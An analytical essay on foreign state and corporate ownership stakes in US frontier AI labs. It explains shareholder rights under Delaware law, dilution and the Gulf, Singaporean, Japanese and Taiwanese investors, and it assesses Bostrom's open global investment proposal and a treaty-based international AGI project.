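# Foreign sovereign and corporate ownership stakes in frontier AI developers

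## What a share in an AI company gives its owner, and why states might rely on it

Foreign governments and companies own shares in several American frontier labs. These firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX), develop the most capable AI models. The foreign shareholders include state investment funds from the Gulf and Singapore, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

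A stake of this kind may be only an investment, but some writers on AI policy think it could also serve a political purpose. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposed that companies developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as broadly capable as a person) should sell shares all over the world, including to foreign governments. The US government would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Foreigners would then own part of whatever the leading country gains from AI, and would have some reason to trust that country. But the shares are supposed to make US promises believable, and they themselves exist under US law. How serious this problem is depends partly on what a shareholder owns.

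### What a shareholder owns

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, but it gives no direct claim on the company's assets. Someone who owns 1% of Anthropic cannot collect 1% of its chips or a copy of its model. A shareholder has at most four rights against the company: a claim on profits, a vote, some information and a right to sell. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law sets the default terms of these rights, and the company's charter can change many of them.

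A share gives its owner only a limited claim on profits. Section 170 of the Delaware Code allows directors to pay dividends out of a company's surplus or recent profits but doesn't require them to. 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors*, reported that Anthropic has no plans to pay dividends soon. Until it does, a shareholder who wants cash has to sell shares, at a price that depends on what buyers expect future profits to be.

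Under section 212 of the Delaware Code, each share carries one vote unless the company's charter provides for more or fewer. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect directors and do not run the business themselves.

Section 220 gives a shareholder access to a company's records only for a purpose "reasonably related to a stockholder's interest as a stockholder", and only to records that specifically relate to that purpose. The company may insist on confidentiality and black out the rest. Delaware tightened the rule on March 25, 2025. According to *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the amendment limited "books and records" to formal documents such as board minutes and board materials, and excluded the informal emails that shareholders had often requested. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training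 methods are not on the list. A foreign government could use this right to learn about a lab's technology only if board documents described it, and even then it would probably not learn much.

Shareholders also have the right to sell. Delaware treats shares as transferable personal property, though a company can restrict transfers by agreement. Before Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, SmartAsset, a personal finance site, described the private market in them as limited, opaque and subject to the company's own transfer restrictions. Shareholders can also be forced to sell. Section 151 allows a charter to make shares redeemable, so that the company can buy the holder out at a price or formula fixed in advance. One provision covers companies whose government licence depends on who their shareholders are. No such licence exists for frontier labs, but if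 the US government created one, Delaware law would already provide a way to remove foreign holders.

### Share classes and dilution

A share class is a category of shares with its own voting and profit rights. In its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the general public, Anthropic (2026) also sold 313,253,007 "Class N" shares to six American technology companies and TSMC Partners, a subsidiary of TSMC. These buyers paid $83 a share, the same price the public paid for Class A shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the two classes carry identical rights except on voting and conversion. A Class A share has one vote and a Class N share has none unless the law requires it, so TSMC Partners, the foreign buyer, has the same profit rights per share as the public without the usual vote.

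Shares can also carry votes without any claim on profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of Anthropic stock, three of which have no economic rights. One of those three consists of a single share, which elects a majority of the board. Readers therefore can't infer much about control from a headline such as "fund X owns 3% of lab Y" unless they know the class of stock.

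Dilution is the fall in an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares to others. If a holder has *s* of a company's *N* shares and the company issues *m* more to others, the holder's fraction drops from *s/N* to *s/(N + m)*. Anthropic issued about 1.42 billion new shares in the public offering and the private sale combined. Lichtenberg put 846.8 million shares at about 5% of the company, implying about 17 billion in total. By that rough count, an investor who held 1% before the offering and bought nothing in it held about 0.92% afterward.

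That investor was not necessarily any poorer, because Anthropic took in about $117.6 billion for the new shares, before fees, so the smaller stake was in a larger company. Whether old holders lose value depends on the price of the new shares. Suppose a company worth *V* has *N* shares and sells *m* new ones at *p* each. A holder of *s* old shares then has a stake worth *s(V + pm)/(N + m)*, which equals its former value of *sV/N* exactly when the newcomers pay the existing value per share, *p = V/N*. If they pay less, value moves from the old holders to the new ones. In the extreme case, if a company worth $100 with 100 shares gives another 100 shares to a favoured party for nothing, every old share falls from $1 to 50 cents.

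Some writers worry that dilution could be used as a political weapon, with a company issuing enough new shares to the government or its friends to drastically shrink other shareholders' stakes. Delaware law gives directors considerable room to issue shares. Section 161 lets them issue new shares up to the number the charter authorizes, and section 152 makes their judgement of the value of what the company receives in return conclusive unless there was actual fraud. Stock exchange rules and the directors' duties to shareholders impose some limits, but these were designed to restrain a company's managers rather than a government.

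### State investors, and two meanings of "home"

Many of the foreign holders are sovereign wealth funds (investment funds owned by a state), such as Singapore's GIC. Rozanov, who proposed an early definition of the term in 2005, argues that no such fund is typical because they differ in structure, policy objectives, time horizon and openness. Two funds with identical shares in a lab may therefore hold them for quite different purposes.

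In 2008 a group of sovereign wealth funds agreed on the *Santiago Principles*, which their association, the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF), still publishes. One stated aim is that funds should invest on the basis of economic and financial risk and return. A government that buys a stake in an AI lab as insurance against American power has a political motive, which is what the principles were meant to reassure recipient countries about.

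Here "home state" means the United States, because a company's home is the state whose law governs it, and the company's side is the more natural one for a question about labs. Investment lawyers use the term for the investor's own country and call the country that receives the money the host state, so "host state" in a treaty or an arbitration award refers to what is called the home state here. Hamad al Suwaidi also used "home" for the fund's country when he spoke of "home and recipient countries" in presenting the Santiago Principles in October 2008, in a speech that the IFSWF quotes. Bostrom uses both terms for the United States, calling it the "host government" in one place and the labs' "home country" in another.

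### What there is to share

AI rents are profits from advanced AI above what is needed to keep the capital and labour in use. Suppose a lab takes in $20 billion in a year. It spends $10 billion on staff, chips and electricity, and its investors need a return of at least $2 billion to keep their money in the lab. The remaining $8 billion is rent. If a rival releases an equally good model and a price war cuts the lab's revenue to $12 billion, the rent is gone, even though the lab still makes an accounting profit of $2 billion.

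Customers now get the $8 billion through lower prices. Bostrom makes the same point about a world with several AGI companies, where competition may eliminate a substantial part of the profits that a monopolist would have kept. So AI can produce very large benefits but quite modest rents, and only the rents make a share in a lab more valuable to a foreign state than a share in anything else.

### Why outsiders might doubt a promise to share

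Suppose the United States expects to lead in AI and promises other countries part of the gains. It has reason to make that promise now because American labs need foreign capital and Taiwanese chips, and Washington doesn't want its rivals to race recklessly or sabotage the leader. But those reasons may not last. *AGI and World Government*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes an extreme case. In its scenario, the first project to develop superintelligence might quickly automate almost the whole economy and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. The project could then choose whether to share power. The essay calls this speculative.

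But the argument requires only that the leader depends less on others as its lead grows, while the sum it promised them increases. Its reasons to keep the promise then weaken as the promise becomes more expensive to keep.

This is a commitment problem, in which others do not believe a promise because its maker will later gain by breaking it. For example, an employer might consider paying for a worker's expensive qualification in return for her promise to stay five years. Once she has the certificate, other firms will offer her more. She may be sincere today, but the employer expects those offers and doesn't pay, so both lose a deal they would have liked. Sincerity helps even less between states, because the government that makes the promise will probably not be the one that has to keep it. Bostrom calls this an "assurance problem". Even if the United States will in fact respect foreign investors,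 they need grounds to be reasonably confident of that beforehand.

One old remedy is a hostage, meaning something of value that one party places in another's power so that its promise will be believed. A landlord, for example, believes a tenant's promise to look after the flat because the landlord holds the tenant's deposit. Bostrom's proposal includes hostages, though it doesn't call them that. American labs could put some of their data centres abroad, where the host countries could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its word.

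When a foreign fund buys into an American AI lab, its money goes to the United States. Section 169 of the Delaware Code also places the stock legally in Delaware for purposes of title and court jurisdiction, wherever the owner lives. The foreign investor therefore appears to have given the United States a hostage, in the sense of an asset it could seize if the investor broke a promise. That might make the investor's promises more credible, such as a promise not to pass advanced chips to a third country, but it does nothing directly for the credibility of American promises. The stake would reassure its foreign owner only if seizing it would hurt someone or something that Washington cares about.

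### Payment, leverage and protection

Claims that foreign stakes "give outsiders a share in AI" tend to conflate three benefits. A stake can deliver any one of them without the others, so each needs a separate test.

A share entitles its owner to part of the company's profits. For this to be worth much, the labs must earn rents, the rents must reach shareholders, and the shares must remain valid. The owner doesn't need voting rights, as TSMC's Class N stock shows. A buyer who pays the market price has already paid for the profits investors expect, and gains only if the company does better than that.

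Leverage means a say in what the lab does. Investors can get it formally through votes and board seats, but a lab that needs more money from an investor may listen even without them. Bostrom counts buying shares as one of six ways foreign governments can influence an AGI company. The others are regulating its products in their own markets, suing in American courts if it neglects a public mission it has adopted, using ordinary diplomacy, making international agreements and seizing its local assets. A shareholding's value as leverage therefore depends on how much influence it adds to what a government already has through these other channels.

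Protection means that the stake deters the home state from acting against the outsider. In Bostrom's account, this works mainly through influential Americans, who have their own reason to oppose confiscation if they own the same shares. He notes that multinational companies do something similar when they bring prominent local families into projects in countries with uncertain rule of law.

But that mechanism protects the shares, and a government may worry much more about its country's access to the technology. The United States could honour every foreign share and still refuse to sell its best models to the shareholder's government. Bostrom accepts this, and writes that rival states might pursue their own AGI projects even if they were heavily invested in American labs and fairly confident that Washington would respect their property, because they would still fear being cut off from the technology.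 And if the United States nationalized a lab and paid its shareholders the full market price, a foreign fund would get its money but have no claim on anything the lab built afterwards.

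## Which foreign states and companies own parts of the leading US labs

By December 2026, state investors from the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Oman and Singapore had bought into at least one of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Companies from Japan and Taiwan had done so too. The largest known foreign stake belongs to the Japanese company SoftBank, which has committed tens of billions of dollars for roughly 13% of OpenAI. The state funds appear to own much less, but the only reported percentage is for Singapore's GIC, at about 1% of Anthropic.

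Disclosure rules help explain the gaps. A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus, a document that describes the company to buyers. It must name every holder the company knows to own more than 5% of a class of its voting shares, but it can omit smaller holders. OpenAI is still private and has not published a prospectus.

Each row below records purchases, and a holder may have sold some of its shares since.

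| Holder | Country | Lab | First known purchase | Amount invested | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | UAE (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Before February 2026 | Not public | Not public |
| MGX | UAE (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI | 2024 | Not public | Not public |
| MGX | UAE (Abu Dhabi) | xAI, now SpaceX | By early 2026 | Not public | Not public |
| Mubadala, through a subsidiary | UAE (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | March 2024 | About $500 million | Not public |
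| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | xAI, now SpaceX | December 2024 | Not public | Not public |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic | September 2025 | Not public | Not public |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | xAI, now SpaceX | Early 2026 | $3 billion | Not public |
| Oman Investment Authority | Oman | xAI, now SpaceX | December 2024 | Not public | Not public |
| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic | September 2025 | More than $4.5 billion | About 1% (October 2026) |
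| Temasek | Singapore | Anthropic | By May 2026 | Not public | Not public |
| SoftBank | Japan | OpenAI | 2024 | $64.6 billion, including sums promised in February 2026 | About 13% once paid in full |
| TSMC Partners | Taiwan | Anthropic | November 2026 | Part of a $26 billion sale to seven buyers | Not public |

### How Gulf money entered Anthropic

The first Gulf owners of Anthropic bought their shares from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in 2022. FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic and held 7.84% of it. In February 2024 a US judge let FTX sell the stake. According to Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*, which relayed a CNBC report, several state funds were potential buyers and Anthropic had privately ruled out Saudi Arabia. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* gives national security as the reason. Anthropic's founders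 had the right to reject a buyer but took no part in the fundraising.

Abu Dhabi was not refused, and a subsidiary of Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, bought the largest block in March 2024 for about $500 million. DAMAC, a private property group in Dubai, paid $50 million for about 1.67 million Anthropic shares, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. The value of even a publicized holding can be uncertain. DAMAC's chairman, Hussain Sajwani, said in November 2026 that its stake was worth around $3 billion, while Forbes put it at about 0.1% of the company and $1.9 billion.

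A Gulf state became a part-owner of Anthropic in 2024 through the FTX sale, but Anthropic received none of the money, which went towards repaying FTX's customers.

Anthropic began seeking investment from the Gulf in 2025. That July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees of the plan in a message that soon leaked (Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*). He acknowledged the ethical problem. In September Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, among the significant investors in a $13 billion funding round.

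Accounts differ on how sharp a reversal this was. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) said Anthropic had "previously ignored" Middle Eastern state money. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company had first ruled out the region's money on national security and moral grounds, then backtracked. The reported Saudi refusal fits Semafor's account better, since Anthropic had evidently considered the question by 2024. But that refusal concerned only one country, and Anthropic is not known to have objected to Mubadala.

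### The 2026 rounds

MGX became the most prominent Gulf investor in the labs. Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 founded it, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that MGX already owned part of Anthropic when it co-led a $30 billion funding round in February 2026. MGX then joined a $65 billion round in May and bought more shares in the public offering in November.

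Singapore's investment was similar in size or larger. According to a GIC statement (2026), the fund led the February round with the American investment firm Coatue, after making a significant investment the previous September. GIC also co-led the May round, in which MGX and Temasek, Singapore's other large state investor, were significant participants. By October GIC had invested more than $4.5 billion and owned about 1% of Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026).

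While these funds were investing, Anthropic's valuation, including the new money, rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. A billion dollars therefore bought about 0.55% of the company in the first of those rounds, 0.26% in the second and 0.10% in the third. At the offer price in November, which valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, it bought less than 0.07%. A government that wanted 1% at that price would have needed about $15 billion, more than three times what GIC had invested.

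MGX hasn't disclosed what percentage of Anthropic it owns. A spokesperson said its stake had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17, but the percentage can't be calculated from that figure because MGX hasn't said what it paid. The shares closed at $88.91 the next day, which would have reduced the gain.

### From xAI to SpaceX

Several Gulf investors that bought shares in xAI now own shares in a different company. The Qatar Investment Authority, the Oman Investment Authority and Kingdom Holding, the investment company of the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, joined an xAI funding round in December 2024 (Hancock, 2026, *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*). MGX and Humain, a Saudi AI company backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, took part in xAI's last round, which raised $20 billion. Humain invested $3 billion and called itself a "significant"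 minority shareholder.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, absorbed xAI in February 2026, and Humain's xAI shares became SpaceX shares. The deal reportedly valued SpaceX at about $1 trillion and xAI at about $250 billion. At those valuations, xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company, so a 1% stake in xAI became a stake of about 0.2% in SpaceX. The stake was worth the same on paper, but its value now depended on rocket launches and satellite internet as well as AI.

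The merger also gave some SpaceX investors a stake in an AI lab they had never chosen to invest in. International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi Holding, both from Abu Dhabi, invested in SpaceX in 2022. If they kept their shares, they became part-owners of xAI's business in 2026.

SpaceX listed in June, raising $75 billion at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to prospectus figures cited in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Its shareholders also profit from a rival lab, Anthropic, which leases computing capacity from SpaceX. MGX has backed Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so it depends less on any one lab succeeding. But holding stakes in all three would help much less if competition between the labs destroyed most of their profits.

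### OpenAI

OpenAI's ownership is harder to determine because the company is still private. When it restructured in October 2025, it said its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI has since raised another $122 billion in a round co-led by MGX, and its most recent valuation is $852 billion. The new shares have probably reduced the foundation's and Microsoft's percentages.

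SoftBank is the main foreign owner of OpenAI. In February 2026 it said it would invest a further $30 billion in instalments over the year, bringing its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%.

OpenAI may be the next lab to list its shares. It announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but warned that a listing "may be a while". When MGX's directors reviewed their investments in October, OpenAI was still preparing for a possible listing.

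### How the foreign stakes compare with American ones

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the public offering and the accompanying private sale. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, takes these figures from the final prospectus. They exclude the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, which would lower both percentages slightly. Amazon's stake is more than fourteen times that of GIC, which describes itself as one of Anthropic's largest investors. At the offer price, Amazon's shares were worth over $200 billion, more than ten times MGX's $20 billion gain, which was calculated at a higher share price.

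TSMC bought a comparatively small stake in Anthropic alongside six American companies: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Micron. Together the seven paid $26 billion for less than 2% of the company, with Google paying about $10 billion of that. Most of them supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. TSMC makes chips for the industry, so it would have an interest in Anthropic's growth even without shares.

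SoftBank owns 13% of OpenAI, a far larger stake than any state fund is known to hold in a leading US lab. Its stake is comparable to Google's share of Anthropic and about half of what Microsoft held in OpenAI after the restructuring.

But a stake held by a Japanese company does not belong to Japan. SoftBank's profits belong to its shareholders, who can live anywhere, and Japan's government has no direct claim on them beyond tax. Taiwan's government has a slightly more direct interest in TSMC's investment, since it owns about 6% of TSMC. GIC invests for the Singaporean state, so Singapore's public finances benefit directly when Anthropic does well. Relative to the sums involved, GIC's 1% may do more to give Singapore a share in AI than SoftBank's 13% does for Japan.

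MGX falls between the two. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reported that MGX had raised nearly $50 billion for a fund that included outside investors' money, and was already investing it in companies such as OpenAI and xAI. Those outside investors will receive part of the profit, so the UAE's real share in the labs is smaller than MGX's holdings suggest. People outside the fund can't calculate how much smaller.

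### What a stock market listing changes

A listing lets shareholders sell on the open market, but existing holders normally sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period after the offering, often about six months.

A foreign government's stake may therefore be temporary even if the United States never acts against it. GIC says it intends to stay, and the head of its technology investment group, Chris Emanuel, wrote the day after Anthropic's debut that the fund invests "through the IPO and beyond" (Chong, 2026, *‘IPO and beyond’*). But later management, or a government short of cash, could decide to sell. TSMC Partners can also eventually sell its non-voting shares, which under Anthropic's charter will generally become ordinary voting shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.

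Listing also makes the shares easier to buy. Anthropic was the most-traded stock at online brokerages in Singapore on its first day of trading (Lim, 2026, *Anthropic’s listing draws massive interest from S’pore retail investors*). Its Singaporean owners now include both the state, through GIC and Temasek, and private individuals with brokerage accounts. Bostrom's proposal calls for this sort of broad access, although such access helps only people who have savings to invest and a broker that offers American shares.

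A lab also loses much of its power to choose its owners when it lists its shares. In 2024 Anthropic's founders could reject a buyer for FTX's Anthropic shares, but they cannot veto ordinary trades on Nasdaq. A Saudi fund could now buy Anthropic stock through a broker unless the US government objected. Any policy Anthropic still has on Gulf money can apply only to shares it sells directly.

Some of the missing percentages may soon become public. Large investment managers must report their American-listed shares to the SEC every quarter, and several sovereign wealth funds, including Temasek and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, already do so. The first reports to cover Anthropic are due in February 2027.

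## The case that wide foreign ownership protects outsiders

Foreign governments own small stakes in the American labs today, without any special promise from Washington. Bostrom's "open global investment" proposal would have them own much more and receive such promises. He thinks current arrangements already come fairly close to it, so its supporters could do a lot by resisting nationalization. He offers the proposal for comparison with other plans and doesn't claim great confidence in it.

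### The company and its owners

In the fullest version in Bostrom's paper, one American company, "AGI Corp", would be listed on a stock exchange and sell shares widely in a public offering, open to individuals, pension funds and governments anywhere. Bostrom would encourage even America's strategic rivals to invest, perhaps up to a high limit such as 20% for any one country. No state fund has reported a stake close to that size in a leading lab. At the November offer price, 20% of Anthropic would have cost about $300 billion.

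A share's voting power need not match its claim on profits. In Bostrom's illustration, every share has a claim on profits, but a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. Anyone in the world could buy class A shares, while classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. Some class C shares would go to founders. The United States could also offer class C shares to countries that join its export controls on chips.

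Under such a scheme, an investor's share of the profits can be very different from its share of control. If 1% of the shares were class C and the rest class A, the class C holders would have about 91% of the votes. A foreign state could own a fifth of the company through class A shares and have less than 2% of the votes.

The United States would keep its ordinary regulatory powers. It could block a product it considered unsafe, stop development until the company met a security standard, or vet technical staff to prevent espionage. But it would give up the option of taking the company or its profits. American leaders would periodically repeat the pledges against nationalization, confiscatory taxes and forced sales. Ideally they would also write them into statutes and treaties, though Bostrom considers even informal statements better than nothing.

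In the single-company version, the government might also help AGI Corp pull ahead, for instance by subsidizing it, letting it buy its competitors and limiting their access to chips. Bostrom doesn't favour either this version or one with several labs, which is closer to the present. Shareholders in a monopolist would probably earn more, but they would depend on a single company and on the government that favoured it. If there were several labs, they could spread their money across them, as MGX has done.

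### Property law compared with treaties

Bostrom thinks a foreign government that wants a share of AI's benefits would be safer buying stock, which American property law protects, than relying on a treaty. His main evidence is the United States' record on international agreements. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to cooperate on atomic energy, and to continue after the war unless both sides decided to stop. Britain took part in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology, and the British had to develop their own bomb at great expense.

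Treaties ratified by the Senate are firmer, but Congress can override them with a later statute, and the other party then has no remedy in American courts. Property has constitutional protection because the Fifth Amendment requires due process and just compensation when the government takes it, and foreign shareholders can sue to enforce this. Bostrom acknowledges that the US government has frozen or seized foreign assets during national security crises, and that the wartime internment of Japanese Americans cost many of them their property. In 1988 Congress granted each survivor $20,000 in reparations. He argues that such cases are rare and controversial, which shows how strong the protection normally is.

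Bostrom's description of the law seems right, but one of his examples supports him less than he suggests. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, the United States guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux. The army seized the land in 1876 and 1877, after prospectors found gold there. Bostrom rightly presents this as a broken treaty, but in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the seizure was an illegal taking of property and awarded the Sioux about $100 million. They have refused the money because they want the land back. So the protection he recommends did work, but it took a century and produced only money.

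The British case has a similar limit. Britain wanted to know how to build an atomic bomb. If it had owned shares in the Manhattan Project, they might have entitled it to compensation in 1946, but probably not to the designs.

### Owners with something to lose

Laws last longer when powerful people benefit from them. Bostrom compares AI labs with defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which depend heavily on the US government but have mostly kept their profits and independence by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in politically important districts. AI labs can lobby too, but they employ few people for their size, and voters may blame them for unemployment. If they also make enormous profits, they become a tempting target. Bostrom proposes giving many influential people, in America and abroad, a financial stake in leaving the labs alone.

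This mechanism should work best against a nationalization of the whole company, which would hit American and foreign owners together. It would work less well against a measure aimed only at foreigners, such as a forced sale by foreign funds, because American shareholders would lose little and some might gain by buying the stock cheaply. The mechanism's value depends heavily on the law governing such measures and, more broadly, on whether the home state would keep its pledges.

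Bostrom also wants America's rivals to have a stake, so that they could share in the first AGI instead of resenting or sabotaging it. In Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), he restated the idea as cross-investment, with Chinese investors buying into American AI companies and Americans into Chinese ones so that each side would gain from the other's success. He advised countries outside the main AI centres to buy in as well, and to try to attract data centres while they still have bargaining power.

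Bostrom writes that share ownership would not at present make rivals give up their own AI projects, but it might make those projects smaller or less urgent. It could matter more if everyone became convinced that racing to AGI was extremely dangerous. A government might then be willing to slow down on its own, and a share in the leading developer's profits would make that easier.

Bostrom argues that a shareholding can reassure governments because they can see and value it beforehand. AI's gains might be so large that nobody needs much of a share, but he thinks governments are unlikely to find that prospect realistic enough to comfort them. In his example, one slightly generous person controls 1,000 galaxies and could provide everyone now alive with ten solar systems by giving away 0.1% of them. He also notes that some people care about their position relative to others, and no payout can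 satisfy all of them. The case about rivals seems weakest to me here, since military competition is largely about relative position. A state that owns 5% of a lab that mainly benefits its rival gets richer but may still fall further behind.

A further objection to cross-investment with China, raised by a reader of Bostrom's paper, is that Chinese law protects investors less reliably than American law does. Bostrom answered that a Chinese version would by definition include reasonably reliable assurances, so the weakness of Chinese law makes such a version less likely but no less desirable. That is logically fair, but it means that American investors would already need much of the trust that cross-investment is supposed to create.

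### Devices that make seizure costly

Bostrom adds several practical measures in case pledges and self-interest are not enough. Labs could put some intellectual property in overseas holding companies, as oil and mining companies do when they operate under unstable governments. They could also keep data centres and model weights in several countries, so that a seizure in the United States would not take everything the company owns. This works better for data centres than for weights, because weights can be copied. A copy stored abroad might preserve foreign access to a model, but the United States would still have the copy it seized.

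The most forceful device is a shared off switch. Each of *M* countries would hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to American data centres, which would run only while they kept receiving messages from at least *N* countries. Suppose nine countries have keys and the data centres need messages from four. The data centres would keep running if five countries stopped sending, but would shut down if a sixth stopped too. No single government could blackmail the company, but a two-thirds majority could halt it until the United States respected the rights of the company's shareholders.

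The switch would be in buildings on American soil, where a government determined to seize the lab might have time to remove it. The American government would also have to agree to its installation. If it did, other countries would have much better evidence of its intentions than a speech could give them.

### Is open investment fairer than an American national project?

Bostrom also argues that open investment is fairer than nationalization. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that ranges from 0 (everyone has an equal share) to nearly 1 (very few people have almost everything). The coefficient for global wealth is about 0.89. Nobody has measured it properly for global share ownership, but he estimates that it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares and about 35% of all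 wealth.

For comparison, Bostrom imagines a nationalized project in which every American has an equal stake and everyone else has none. When a fraction *p* of the population shares something equally and the rest get nothing, the Gini coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people, so the coefficient would be about 0.96. By this measure, nationalization is the more unequal arrangement, even assuming that Americans would share equally. Bostrom doubts that they would, and points out that Harry Truman, as vice president, did not know the Manhattan Project existed.

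The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is weak evidence. A national project's score depends only on the country's population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so a Chinese project with equal ownership would score 0.83 and look much fairer than open investment, though few people outside China would find that reassuring.

The ranking also reverses at the top of the distribution. The richest 1% of people own almost half the world's wealth and probably a larger part of its shares. If Americans owned a project equally, any 1% of the world's population could own at most 24% of it. Nationalization leaves many more people with nothing, while open investment gives much more to the very rich. The Gini coefficient doesn't settle which is better, but someone mainly concerned with whether outsiders get anything at all has good reason to prefer open investment.

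Bostrom's estimate is also for shares in general, and ownership of the labs may be more concentrated. Amazon and Google, which have many shareholders themselves, together own 28% of Anthropic, but founders, employees and early investors also hold large blocks. That concentration could close the small gap between 0.92 and 0.96. He applies the comparison to influence as well as money, but it can't hold for influence if some shares carry a thousand votes.

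Bostrom argues that taxes make open investment even fairer, because governments would tax the profits and spend the money on their citizens. But he says elsewhere in the paper that a company's taxes go mainly to the country where it is incorporated, which here means Americans would benefit most.

### A treaty-based project with foreign shareholders

Other countries could instead own part of an international project by treaty. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a detailed plan of this kind, modelled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organization that built a global satellite network and gave its member states shares and votes. The author expects many of the specifics to be wrong and offers them for criticism.

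The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and private labs would do the project's work under contract. The equity would be divided as follows.

| Owner | Share of equity | Terms |
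|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion to its share |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion to their shares |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Half split equally between countries, half by population |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% | Sold in stages; companies get no votes |

A country outside the project stays in good standing if it refrains from attacking members and from training frontier models without permission. The 10% is unusual because those countries would receive equity in return for restraint rather than money. If every country qualified, India, with about 18% of the world's people, would get roughly 0.9% of the project. GIC invested more than $4.5 billion for about the same percentage of Anthropic.

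The United States could decide routine matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what limits to put on its values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If companies bought the whole 23% and their non-voting equity didn't count toward the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass the two-thirds mark alone. Only the need for the founders' agreement would then restrain it, and Forethought's draft treaty text omits that requirement.

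The proposal adds physical and technical safeguards to equity and votes. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought proposes these precautions because the United States might take full control of the data centres once the project had created AGI. The encryption would probably protect a stored model better than a model in daily use, because a data centre normally needs decrypted weights to run a model.

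This plan would give outsiders a larger guaranteed role than Bostrom's model, but it would be much harder to set up. Bostrom thinks a treaty organization would take too long and cost governments too much, while current lab owners could accept open investment fairly easily. But he grants that other countries might find an official partnership more legitimate than a foreign company, and might get better tax terms from it. The two plans also overlap, since both add off switches and foreign data centres to ownership, and Bostrom suggests combining several kinds of protection.

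### A fund for people who can't buy shares

Open investment most benefits people who have money to invest. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but argues that they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives, an American national project or a privately held lab. Governments, charities and religious organizations could also buy shares on their behalf.

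An international fund would do this on a larger scale. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes a public or intergovernmental body that would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain, from chipmakers to labs, and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund's value would tend to rise with that of the AI companies, perhaps just when AI was disrupting other countries' economies most. In that sense it would act as insurance, because a country that lost export income to automation could receive larger payments.

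Somebody would have to pay for the shares, and rich countries may not be eager to. Only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. About 1% of Anthropic cost $15 billion at the offer price, and dividing that stake among everyone alive would give each person less than $2 worth of stock. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion global fund to improve developing countries' access to AI (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits*, 2026). If that fund bought Anthropic shares instead, it would own about 0.2% of the company. And because Anthropic doesn't plan to pay dividends soon, a fund that wanted to pay people would have to sell its shares.

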